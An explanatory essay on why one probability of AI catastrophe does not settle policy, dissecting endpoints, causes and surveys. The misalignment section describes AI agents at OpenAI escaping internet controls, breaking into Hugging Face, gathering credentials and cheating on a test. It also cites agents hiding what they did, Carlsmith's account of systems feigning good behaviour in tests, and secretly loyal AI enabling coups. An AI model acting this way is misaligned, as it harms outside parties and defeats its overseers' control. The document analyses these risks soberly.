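# Why a single probability of AI catastrophe does not settle policy

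## The headline probability and the policies it is used to defend

A headline probability is one person's figure for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to catastrophe. Most people who discuss such figures call them p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and since 2023 journalists have asked researchers, executives and officials for theirs. The figure is a poor guide to what the speaker wants governments and companies to do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have all named figures between about 10 and 25%. Hinton wants to slow everything down, Amodei wants a slower industry but keeps building AI, and Buterin wants to speed up the technologies that protect people.

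### A degree of belief about a single event

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. *Not Even Wrong*, by the Cosmos Institute, contrasts p(doom) with Graunt's figure, which anyone with the same records could check. Nobody can check p(doom) this way, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and the event can happen at most once.

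A headline probability is a credence, meaning a degree of belief stated as a probability. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* takes the case of someone who answers 20%. The figure is that person's confidence that catastrophe will happen. It is not a measured frequency from comparable cases, and it does not mean there is a one-in-five chance that catastrophe is already inevitable.

People who make many forecasts can be tested for calibration. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. A single forecast about human extinction cannot be tested this way. A reader who commented on King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) added that the incentives also differ, because overconfident bettors on sports or markets lose money, while people who warn of doom do not expect to be around if they turn out to be right.

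Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips that train many of the leading AI models, attacked Hinton's figure on these grounds in September 2026. "Enough predictions," he said in an interview covered in Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). He added that a number is not scientific just because it comes from a scientist, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right that the 10% is not based on a measurement. Hinton himself told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. But Huang has also insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030. Hinton replied, according to Geo News, that this confidence is misplaced for the same reason, since nobody can show that a risk is close to zero if nobody can calculate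 it.

### What people leave out when they give the number

Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community. The community is a loose group of writers interested in reasoning under uncertainty and, in many cases, AI risk. The term remained an in-joke on LessWrong for years, then spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, began to warn the public about AI.

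On its way out of the forum the term never acquired a fixed meaning. Speakers usually leave out four things.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ in which outcome, or endpoint, they count. Hinton's answer to the BBC concerned AI killing all humans. Others also count a world in which everyone survives but AI systems have taken over. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives separate figures for separate outcomes.

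Estimates also cover different periods. The BBC asked Hinton about the next decade, while his better-known range of 10 to 20%, which Constantin (2026) cites in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, covers "the coming decades". King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. Someone who thinks that today's methods will stall, but that their replacements will be hard to control, can consistently give a low figure for catastrophe by 2030 and a high one for catastrophe by 2100.

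People also leave out the cause. Four recur through the literature:

- Misalignment: AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm.
- Power concentration: a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.
- Structural failure: catastrophe arises from competition, dependence or interaction among many actors, none of whom intends it.

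A component is the part of a headline probability that belongs to one cause, and the split is how the total divides among the components. Hardly anyone who gives a headline probability also gives its split. Bengio came close in 2023, when he put his figure at about 20%, based partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or humans themselves, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. But "AI, or humans themselves" covers both misalignment and misuse, so a reader cannot tell how much lower his figure would be if AI were perfectly obedient.

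Finally, a single probability omits the policy that the speaker assumes. Another of King's commenters complained that people treat p(doom) as a fact of nature, like the Planck constant, when it depends on what governments and companies do about the danger.

Even one person can give two probabilities for the same outcome. In June 2024, Hinton said that his independent impression of the risk was above 50%, but that his estimate fell to 10 to 20% after he took other people's opinions into account.

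### Four kinds of policy

A pause is an agreed or imposed halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI. Its supporters want to give safety research, law and international agreement time to catch up.

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to beat a rival. The usual rival is China, and President Trump cites that competition when he rejects international rules for AI, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026).

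Under iterative deployment, developers release systems step by step and correct faults as they appear. This approach depends on the faults appearing while people can still correct them.

Some rules target one danger without changing the overall pace of AI development. Constantin describes an October 2026 open letter from about 400 scientists, who want one international organisation to decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities and to log every case in which containment fails.

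Most people who think about the subject favour some mixture of these policies. Still, a government cannot pause and race at the same time, and iterative deployment requires systems to deploy.

### Similar figures, different policies

Hinton has been the most consistent of the public figures. In November 2026 he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him asking whether you would work for a company that worries about safety more than the others do, in the hope that it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy places him firmly on the side of slowing down. He also backs narrower measures: he signed the containment letter, and Portfolio reports that he supports a plan, endorsed by Finland's president and 32 other countries,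 for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and common intergovernmental standards for the most advanced models.

In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later, in a passage quoted in Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, adding that progress would still seem fast. ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. None of these steps would stop development. Kennedy describes the company's position as carrying on in case China gets there first,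 an argument Hinton told her he did not find convincing. The two men now hold fairly similar views on pace, but they disagree about whether a careful developer should stay at the front.

Buterin gave a figure of 12% in August 2025, in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, about whether "d/acc" could protect humanity from superintelligent AI. D/acc, or defensive acceleration, is Buterin's programme of developing protective technologies faster so that defence keeps ahead of attack. It emphasises what to speed up, so it fits poorly with "slow everything down", even though his number falls inside Hinton's range.

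Elon Musk fits the comparison less well. Published figures for his probability of catastrophe range from about 10 to 30% and have no single date. He owns a company that competes with Anthropic, but he answered Amodei's call for a slower pace with "Dario is right".

People with very different estimates of the risk can also support similar rules. Huang, who thinks the risk is negligible and dismisses attempts to put a number on extinction, told the same interviewer that AI labs which lack control of their systems should not ship them, as Constantin reports. On that rule he is close to people who put the risk at one in ten. People inside one company who agree about the danger can act differently on it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving,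 replied in public that Coxon was "correct" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

Similar numbers do sometimes go with similar policies. Bengio, at 20%, signed the same letter as Hinton.

So the number does not determine the policy, but these cases cannot show why. Amodei gave his figure a year before he called for a slowdown, and he may have changed his mind in between. He and Hinton also have different interests, since Hinton has left Google and runs no AI company, while Amodei runs Anthropic, which by Kennedy's account has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure. Values matter too, because two people who agree on a 10% risk of extinction can disagree about how much wealth, medical progress or political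 freedom they would give up to reduce it to 5%. Any of these could explain why Hinton and Amodei favor different policies, even if they agreed on every fact about AI. Isolating the effect of the number would require two people with the same total probability, values and interests who still want opposite policies. Public life does not supply such pairs, so the comparison has to come from a worked numerical example.

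### The complaint about p(doom)

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) take the danger very seriously. Isaac King thinks that AI poses an existential risk, but he wants people who agree with him to stop using the term. He argues that explicit probabilities strike most people as strange, which makes an already strange claim easier to dismiss. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change, he notes, without asking the public to accept anyone's personal probability. He also thinks that a high p(doom) has become a sign of group membership. His most relevant objection for policy is that the term is ambiguous. The events that people call doom may have very different probabilities, and disagreements about them depend on different facts, so King recommends naming the exact class of events being discussed.

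Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects as well. This surprises people, since lists of estimates put him above 95%, and the LessWrong post that reprints his argument, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, opens with its writer's admission of having assumed that Yudkowsky more or less invented the concept. He has five objections:

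1. The useful quantity is the chance of doom given a particular course of action.
2. People with the same number "may have wildly different models" of how the catastrophe would come about.
3. The underlying intuitions are rough log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not), and forcing them into a stated figure may distort a person's thinking.
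4. Most people lack the training in calibration that would make their figure meaningful.
5. Socially the number works like an astrological sign, which does not help anyone think calmly about the facts underneath.

Rough intuitions, untrained forecasters and tribal habits are reasons to trust the figure less, and better forecasting could in principle fix these problems. But even if everybody's figure were perfectly calibrated, it still wouldn't specify an action or show the models behind it.

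Take the missing action. Someone's headline probability is an average over the policies that person expects, each weighted by how likely it seems:

P(doom) = Σ P(policy) × P(doom | policy)

The sum runs over every policy that might be adopted, and P(doom | policy) is the chance of catastrophe if that policy is chosen. Suppose one person thinks that a strict treaty would remove nearly all the danger but that no treaty is coming, and another thinks that a treaty would change nothing. Both can arrive at a total of 20%. Only the first has any reason to campaign for a treaty, and that reason depends entirely on the terms on the right, which can't be worked out from the total.

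People can also reach the same probability from different assumptions that favor different policies. Bengio reached about 20% by combining an even chance that human-level AI arrives soon with a high chance of harm if it does. Someone certain that it would arrive, but who put the chance of harm afterwards at one in five, would also say 20%. On Bengio's assumptions, delaying human-level AI would help a great deal, while the other person might reasonably focus on whatever makes the outcome good in four cases out of five and bad in the fifth.

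Yudkowsky would ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction, instead of a probability. Readers of the post objected to that question too. They asked whose policy he meant (a treaty's, an American regulator's, a company's?), why it should be a single policy when several insufficient measures might be enough together, and what "prevent" could mean when any policy leaves some risk. One commenter defended "What's your P(AI takeover)?" as an entirely reasonable question, but most valued probabilities that specify both how misaligned the systems are and what people do about it. The post's writer suggested a smaller change, which is to separate the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. This distinguishes how hard the problem is from how well humanity will handle it. A commenter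 objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger.

Yudkowsky's question at least asks for a policy outright, whereas p(doom) leaves the listener to guess one. That guess is unreliable even if nobody disputes the figure, because the outcomes people lump together as doom plausibly need different interventions to prevent them, as the LessWrong post *taboo p doom* points out.

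The same headline probability of AI catastrophe is compatible with more than one policy. Anyone who uses the number to defend a policy also has to say which causes of catastrophe it combines and how each policy would affect them.

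## What counts as a catastrophe

People need to define AI catastrophe before they can divide a single probability of it among its causes. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, means human extinction, which he describes in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* as "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath".

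### Five endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent human disempowerment: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

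These definitions are demanding. Extinction means that no one survives, so a disaster could kill billions without causing it. People live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the last survivors would die. A collapse is irreversible only if the survivors never recover, even after centuries, and they could recover without rebuilding today's institutions. Disempowerment doesn't require a disaster. People could hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems do the job better, until governments still have formal authority but can no longer change anything important.

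A fourth endpoint is a takeover in which AI systems come to govern the world but leave people alive. Paul Christiano thinks human survival would depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared even a small amount about people, and he gives several reasons why they might. If humans can never reverse the takeover, they are permanently disempowered even if everyone lives. But people could also be disempowered without a takeover, by losing their influence to competing automated systems that no human or machine governs.

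Lasting human tyranny fits the three-part scheme less well. If a dictator used AI to rule the world forever, nearly everyone would be powerless, but a human would still be in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence has to be distributed among people for humanity to count as having it. A long but temporary tyranny is also hard to classify. One reader of Christiano's estimates imagined an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years before things improve. Someone asked about irreversible damage might leave that future out, even though it would be terrible.

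Forecasters sometimes estimate the probability of outcomes milder than lasting tyranny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This would be much less severe than lasting tyranny, because countries have escaped authoritarian governments before.

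The endpoints can overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. For any two endpoints A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A takeover that kills everyone belongs under both takeover and extinction, and the last term stops it from counting twice.

### One person's 20%, 22% and 46%

Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much the probability of catastrophe depends on which outcome counts as one. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build.

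He estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of those 20 points, 11 are for deaths from an AI takeover and 9 are for deaths without one, for example from more destructive wars or terrorism.

Finally, he put the probability that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years at 46%. That figure includes every takeover and every case of mass death, plus 15 percentage points for other failures. His examples were people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments made during very fast change.

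The figures fit together like this, in percentage points:

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| No AI takeover | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | 46 |

The chance of takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%, because the 22% for takeover and the 20% for mass death both include the 11 points in the top left cell. The 15 points for other failures bring the total to 46%.

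More than half of the 46% (24 points, or 52%) involves no takeover, and more than half involves no mass death within the ten years. Christiano could therefore truthfully answer 20%, 22% or 46% to "What's your p(doom)?" without changing his mind. He could say 15% if the question were only about takeover by systems that humans build. For literal extinction, he would have to go below 20%, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

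Christiano's 46% is almost four times Vitalik Buterin's 12%, but their estimates of mass death or extinction differ by a factor of about two. Buterin gave at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050, which is at least three-quarters of his total. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die, which is 43% of his total. This comparison is rough because the two use different deadlines, and Buterin's figure counts extinction while Christiano's counts the death of more than half of humanity.

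Christiano assumes in all his estimates that people will make a realistic effort to prevent disaster. When a reader put the chance of disaster above 95% without effective intervention, Christiano replied that he would put the chance of human-built systems taking over at about 50% if people made no effort to avoid it, compared with 15% all things considered. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the figure might reach 80 or 90%. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario, because it is hard to separate regulation from the voluntary measures that companies take anyway.

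The 35-point gap between 15% and 50% comes from what Christiano expects other people to do. The 15% assumes that people do safety work, so an official who cut that work because of the 15% would be removing one of the assumptions behind it.

Christiano warned that his answers varied from day to day and told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. The numbers are also three years old. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This concerns control, so it bears more directly on his 22% than on his 20%.

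### How wording moves survey answers

Surveys of AI researchers usually put several endpoints into one question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, as part of a series run by the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 they gave each participant one of three similar questions about AI and "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), prints the questions with the answers:

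| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The loss-of-control question is narrower than the general one, because any extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances. The narrower event therefore cannot be more probable, yet researchers gave it a higher median and mean probability. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. A plausible explanation for the higher estimates is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

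The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer at least 10%. The share who answered at least 10% differs by only four percentage points between the two groups. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors for samples of this size, so the difference is probably real but modest.

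Changing the question format had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues also asked every participant to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean probability given to "extremely bad" was 9%, a little over half the mean for the general extinction question.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group published the results of the 2024 round only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%. The mean moved less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter of respondents, on the other hand, answered 1% or less,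 according to the quartiles quoted by Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

About 10% of the invited researchers responded to the 2024 round. They answered in December of that year, so the results cannot reflect later events. More fundamentally, the question does not separate extinction from disempowerment, so a researcher who answers 10% might think that extinction is the whole danger, or that AI will almost certainly leave everyone alive but might leave them powerless.

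Organisers of a public event on existential risk at Harvard University adapted the general question for their audience and added "unimpeded" in parentheses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer before the event as 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The added word may well have raised the answers, since Christiano's estimate of takeover by human-built systems rises from 15% to about 50% when he assumes no effort to prevent it. But the attendees were probably more worried than most people to begin with, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, so nobody can tell how much the word contributed.

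### Catastrophes that fall short of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and it published the results in 2023. The participants included 88 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

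The participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12% among the AI experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. The experts' median was four times their median for human extinction, and the superforecasters' was more than five times theirs. The institute used a similar threshold when it questioned experts again in the spring of 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

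Other researchers use a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. For the study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by that standard between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Even with pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality.

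The tournament's threshold, the death of a tenth of today's population, is about 830 million deaths, or roughly 830 times a threshold of one million. A financial loss of $100 billion can occur without any deaths.

News reports can obscure this difference. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills all humans, says not all estimates are that alarming, and then cites the expert study as finding a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The article explains what the experts meant by catastrophic, but a reader who remembers only the percentages will think that Hinton and the 272 experts agree.

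### What refuges can and cannot prevent

Policies act on some endpoints and miss others. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

E means that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every endpoint after C. The last term covers endpoints reached without C, which could happen through gradual disempowerment.

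Food reserves and refuges (stocked shelters where a small population could outlast a disaster) raise Q. Reserves could feed people after a war had destroyed harvests, and refuges could keep a group isolated until a pandemic burned out. Neither affects the last term, because stored food and shelter would not help people who had lost control of their institutions but could still buy food.

Suppose, for illustration, that food reserves and refuges would let humanity recover in a third of the cases in which most people die without a takeover. That would remove 3 of the 9 points Christiano assigns to those cases, lowering his 46% to 43%. His 22% for takeover would stay the same. His 20% for mass death might also stay the same, because a refuge that shelters a few thousand people can prevent extinction even if most humans still die. Large food reserves could lower the 20%, but only if they kept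 more than half of humanity alive.

Refuges would probably help less with the 11 points in which a takeover kills most people. AI systems trying to leave no survivors could search for the refuges, and anyone who came out would find the same systems in charge.

Disempowerment calls for different measures. Sienicki and Sienicki point to decision rights, institutions' dependence on AI and whether people can in practice take back what they have delegated. A law requiring every agency to be able to run without its AI systems would address this directly, but it would do little for people starving after a war.

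Which outcome counts as the catastrophe matters less for policies that act earlier in the chain of events. Christiano wrote that whether the chance of everyone literally dying is 10%, 50% or 90% makes little difference to what he chooses to work on, since a world run by AI systems that don't care much about humans would be bad either way. His work aims to prevent takeover, and success would also prevent the killings and disempowerment that follow from it. By his own figures, success would still leave at least 24 of the 46 points.

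## Four causes of catastrophe and what reduces each

The same catastrophe can have different causes, and a measure that blocks one cause may do nothing about another. A terrorist with help from an AI model could start a pandemic that killed most of humanity, and so could an AI system that released a pathogen because people stood in the way of its plans. AI companies might stop the terrorist by checking who their customers are, but those checks wouldn't apply to the AI system, because it isn't a customer. Misalignment, misuse, power concentration and structural failure arise in different ways, so the most direct remedy for each is different.

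### Misalignment

A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it may plan well and act competently in doing so.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out step by step how this could end in catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. His argument has six premises, and he gave each one a credence assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the running product of these credences.

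| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
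| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the technical argument concerns the third premise. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, and they do not directly choose or fully understand the aims it ends up with. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence. A system that plans well but has the wrong aim therefore has a reason to acquire these things and to resist anyone who interferes. If its aims reach far enough into the future, it also has a reason to behave well during tests, since developers deploy the systems that pass. Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance.

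Next, some developers will deploy a system despite their doubts because it is useful, which puts pressure on more careful rivals to do the same. When the system starts to seek power, people may notice and shut it down. Premise 5 covers the cases in which they fail, perhaps because the system has copied itself onto too many computers, or because so much of the economy runs on systems like it that switching them off would do too much damage.

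Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%. He also reported that the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used his lowest and highest plausible credences for the premises, so the decimal places in the table are only there to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

Carlsmith's 10% estimate covers only part of the risk from misalignment. In a footnote, he excludes scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways", which leaves out misuse and power concentration. He also excludes misalignment that leads to catastrophe without any power-seeking. Buterin's 12% is an estimate of the overall risk, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't mean that he and Carlsmith nearly agree.

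The premises also show what each remedy would change. Alignment research, which tries to give systems the aims their developers intend, lowers the credence in premise 3. Halving that credence from 40% to 20% would halve the total, provided the later credences stayed the same. Monitoring systems after release and limiting what they can reach would lower the credences in premises 4 and 5. If nobody could build such systems until 2080, premise 1 and the total would both fall to zero, but only because the argument covers only the years up to 2070. Carlsmith notes that a later cutoff would raise his figure.

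An incident in July 2026 gave unusually direct evidence for this component. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were taking an internal test of their hacking ability at OpenAI. They bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in largely to the agents cheating by looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, then weighed this against the goal of finding the solution. Many agents had found the answer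 days earlier but carried on because they wrongly believed the test's grader would also check how they had got it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", the phrase Carlsmith uses for unintended power-seeking by systems that are still weak enough for people to correct. As in the pattern he describes, the agents collected passwords and administrator rights as a means to another end, but that end was a test score, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* argues that the incident does not mean rogue agents are about to take over, because OpenAI was running the model with limited protections in a research setting.

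Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had already documented 44 cases in May 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

The incident affects the misalignment component because no human directed the attack. The agents' skill is separate evidence that also bears on misuse, since a criminal could deliberately direct equally skilled agents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

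Carlsmith gives three reasons why warning shots may not be enough. First, people can recognise a problem without solving it. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer while the problem remains. Third, some developers will go ahead even when everyone knows about the danger. If no more incidents like this one occur after 2026, the reason could be either better alignment or better concealment.

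### Misuse

When people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, the system does what they ask. A perfectly aligned system, in the sense of one that always obeys its user, would therefore increase this part of the probability of catastrophe.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reduces the chain for weapons of mass destruction to a hazard (a model with dangerous knowledge), an event (the release of a weapon) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Several other things must also go wrong. Someone must want to kill very large numbers of people but lack the ability, and the model's safeguards must fail so that it supplies that ability. The person must then carry out the physical work without getting caught, and the attack must overwhelm medicine and public health. To count as a catastrophe under the stricter endpoints, it must also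 leave humanity unable to recover.

AI matters to this chain because a lack of skill has limited who could carry out such an attack. Few people want to cause mass death, and most of those who do have never had the means. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money.

The most direct remedy is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Chin lists customer checks, detection of malicious use and stronger security to stop thieves from copying a model. Developers can also train models to refuse dangerous requests. These measures work only while developers control access. Once a company has released a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download and run, it can no longer check who uses the model.

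In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in a physical laboratory to test how much ability AI models give novices. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

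Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

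Anyone who had assumed that AI makes novices ten times as likely to succeed should lower the misuse component of their estimate, because an effect that large falls far outside the interval. People who expected a modest benefit can keep their estimate. The models ran without their usual filters, so novices who used the public versions in mid-2025 probably got no more help than this.

The trial used models from mid-2025, though, and AI companies have released much stronger ones since. The participants were novices working alone, whereas a state laboratory or a well-funded group starts with skills that novices lack and might use the same models far better. The trial also covered only biology, so it did not measure the risk of cyberattacks or other forms of misuse.

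The trial provides no evidence about whether AI systems pursue aims of their own, so even if its results make someone less worried about bioterrorism, they are no reason to worry less about misalignment.

### Power concentration

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. They are different from the people behind misuse, and checks on customers do little to stop a company's chief executive, who may be in charge of those checks.

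Every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. Mature democracies rarely see military coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, that check on power disappears. Forethought describes three ways a small group could exploit this.

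- **Open loyalty.** An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, for example, during a crisis in which nobody has time to settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution but secretly work for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. The executive orders one generation of AI systems to build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually an army buys the result.
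- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning strategy. They could use it to build their own forces in secret or to take over other people's.

The three can reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide secret loyalties from auditors who have only weaker systems. A plotter also wouldn't need the whole army, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

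A coup becomes a permanent catastrophe if nobody can undo it. The new rulers could replace even their own supporters with AI systems, so strikes and defections would not threaten them. If their country led in AI, they might be able to extend their control to the rest of the world.

Forethought proposes dividing control over AI. Developers would write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions, have outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought thinks such measures could make the risk very low if people start work on them now. It accepts that a leader close to seizing power could first remove many of the safeguards, but replies that some need more than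 one person's consent to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

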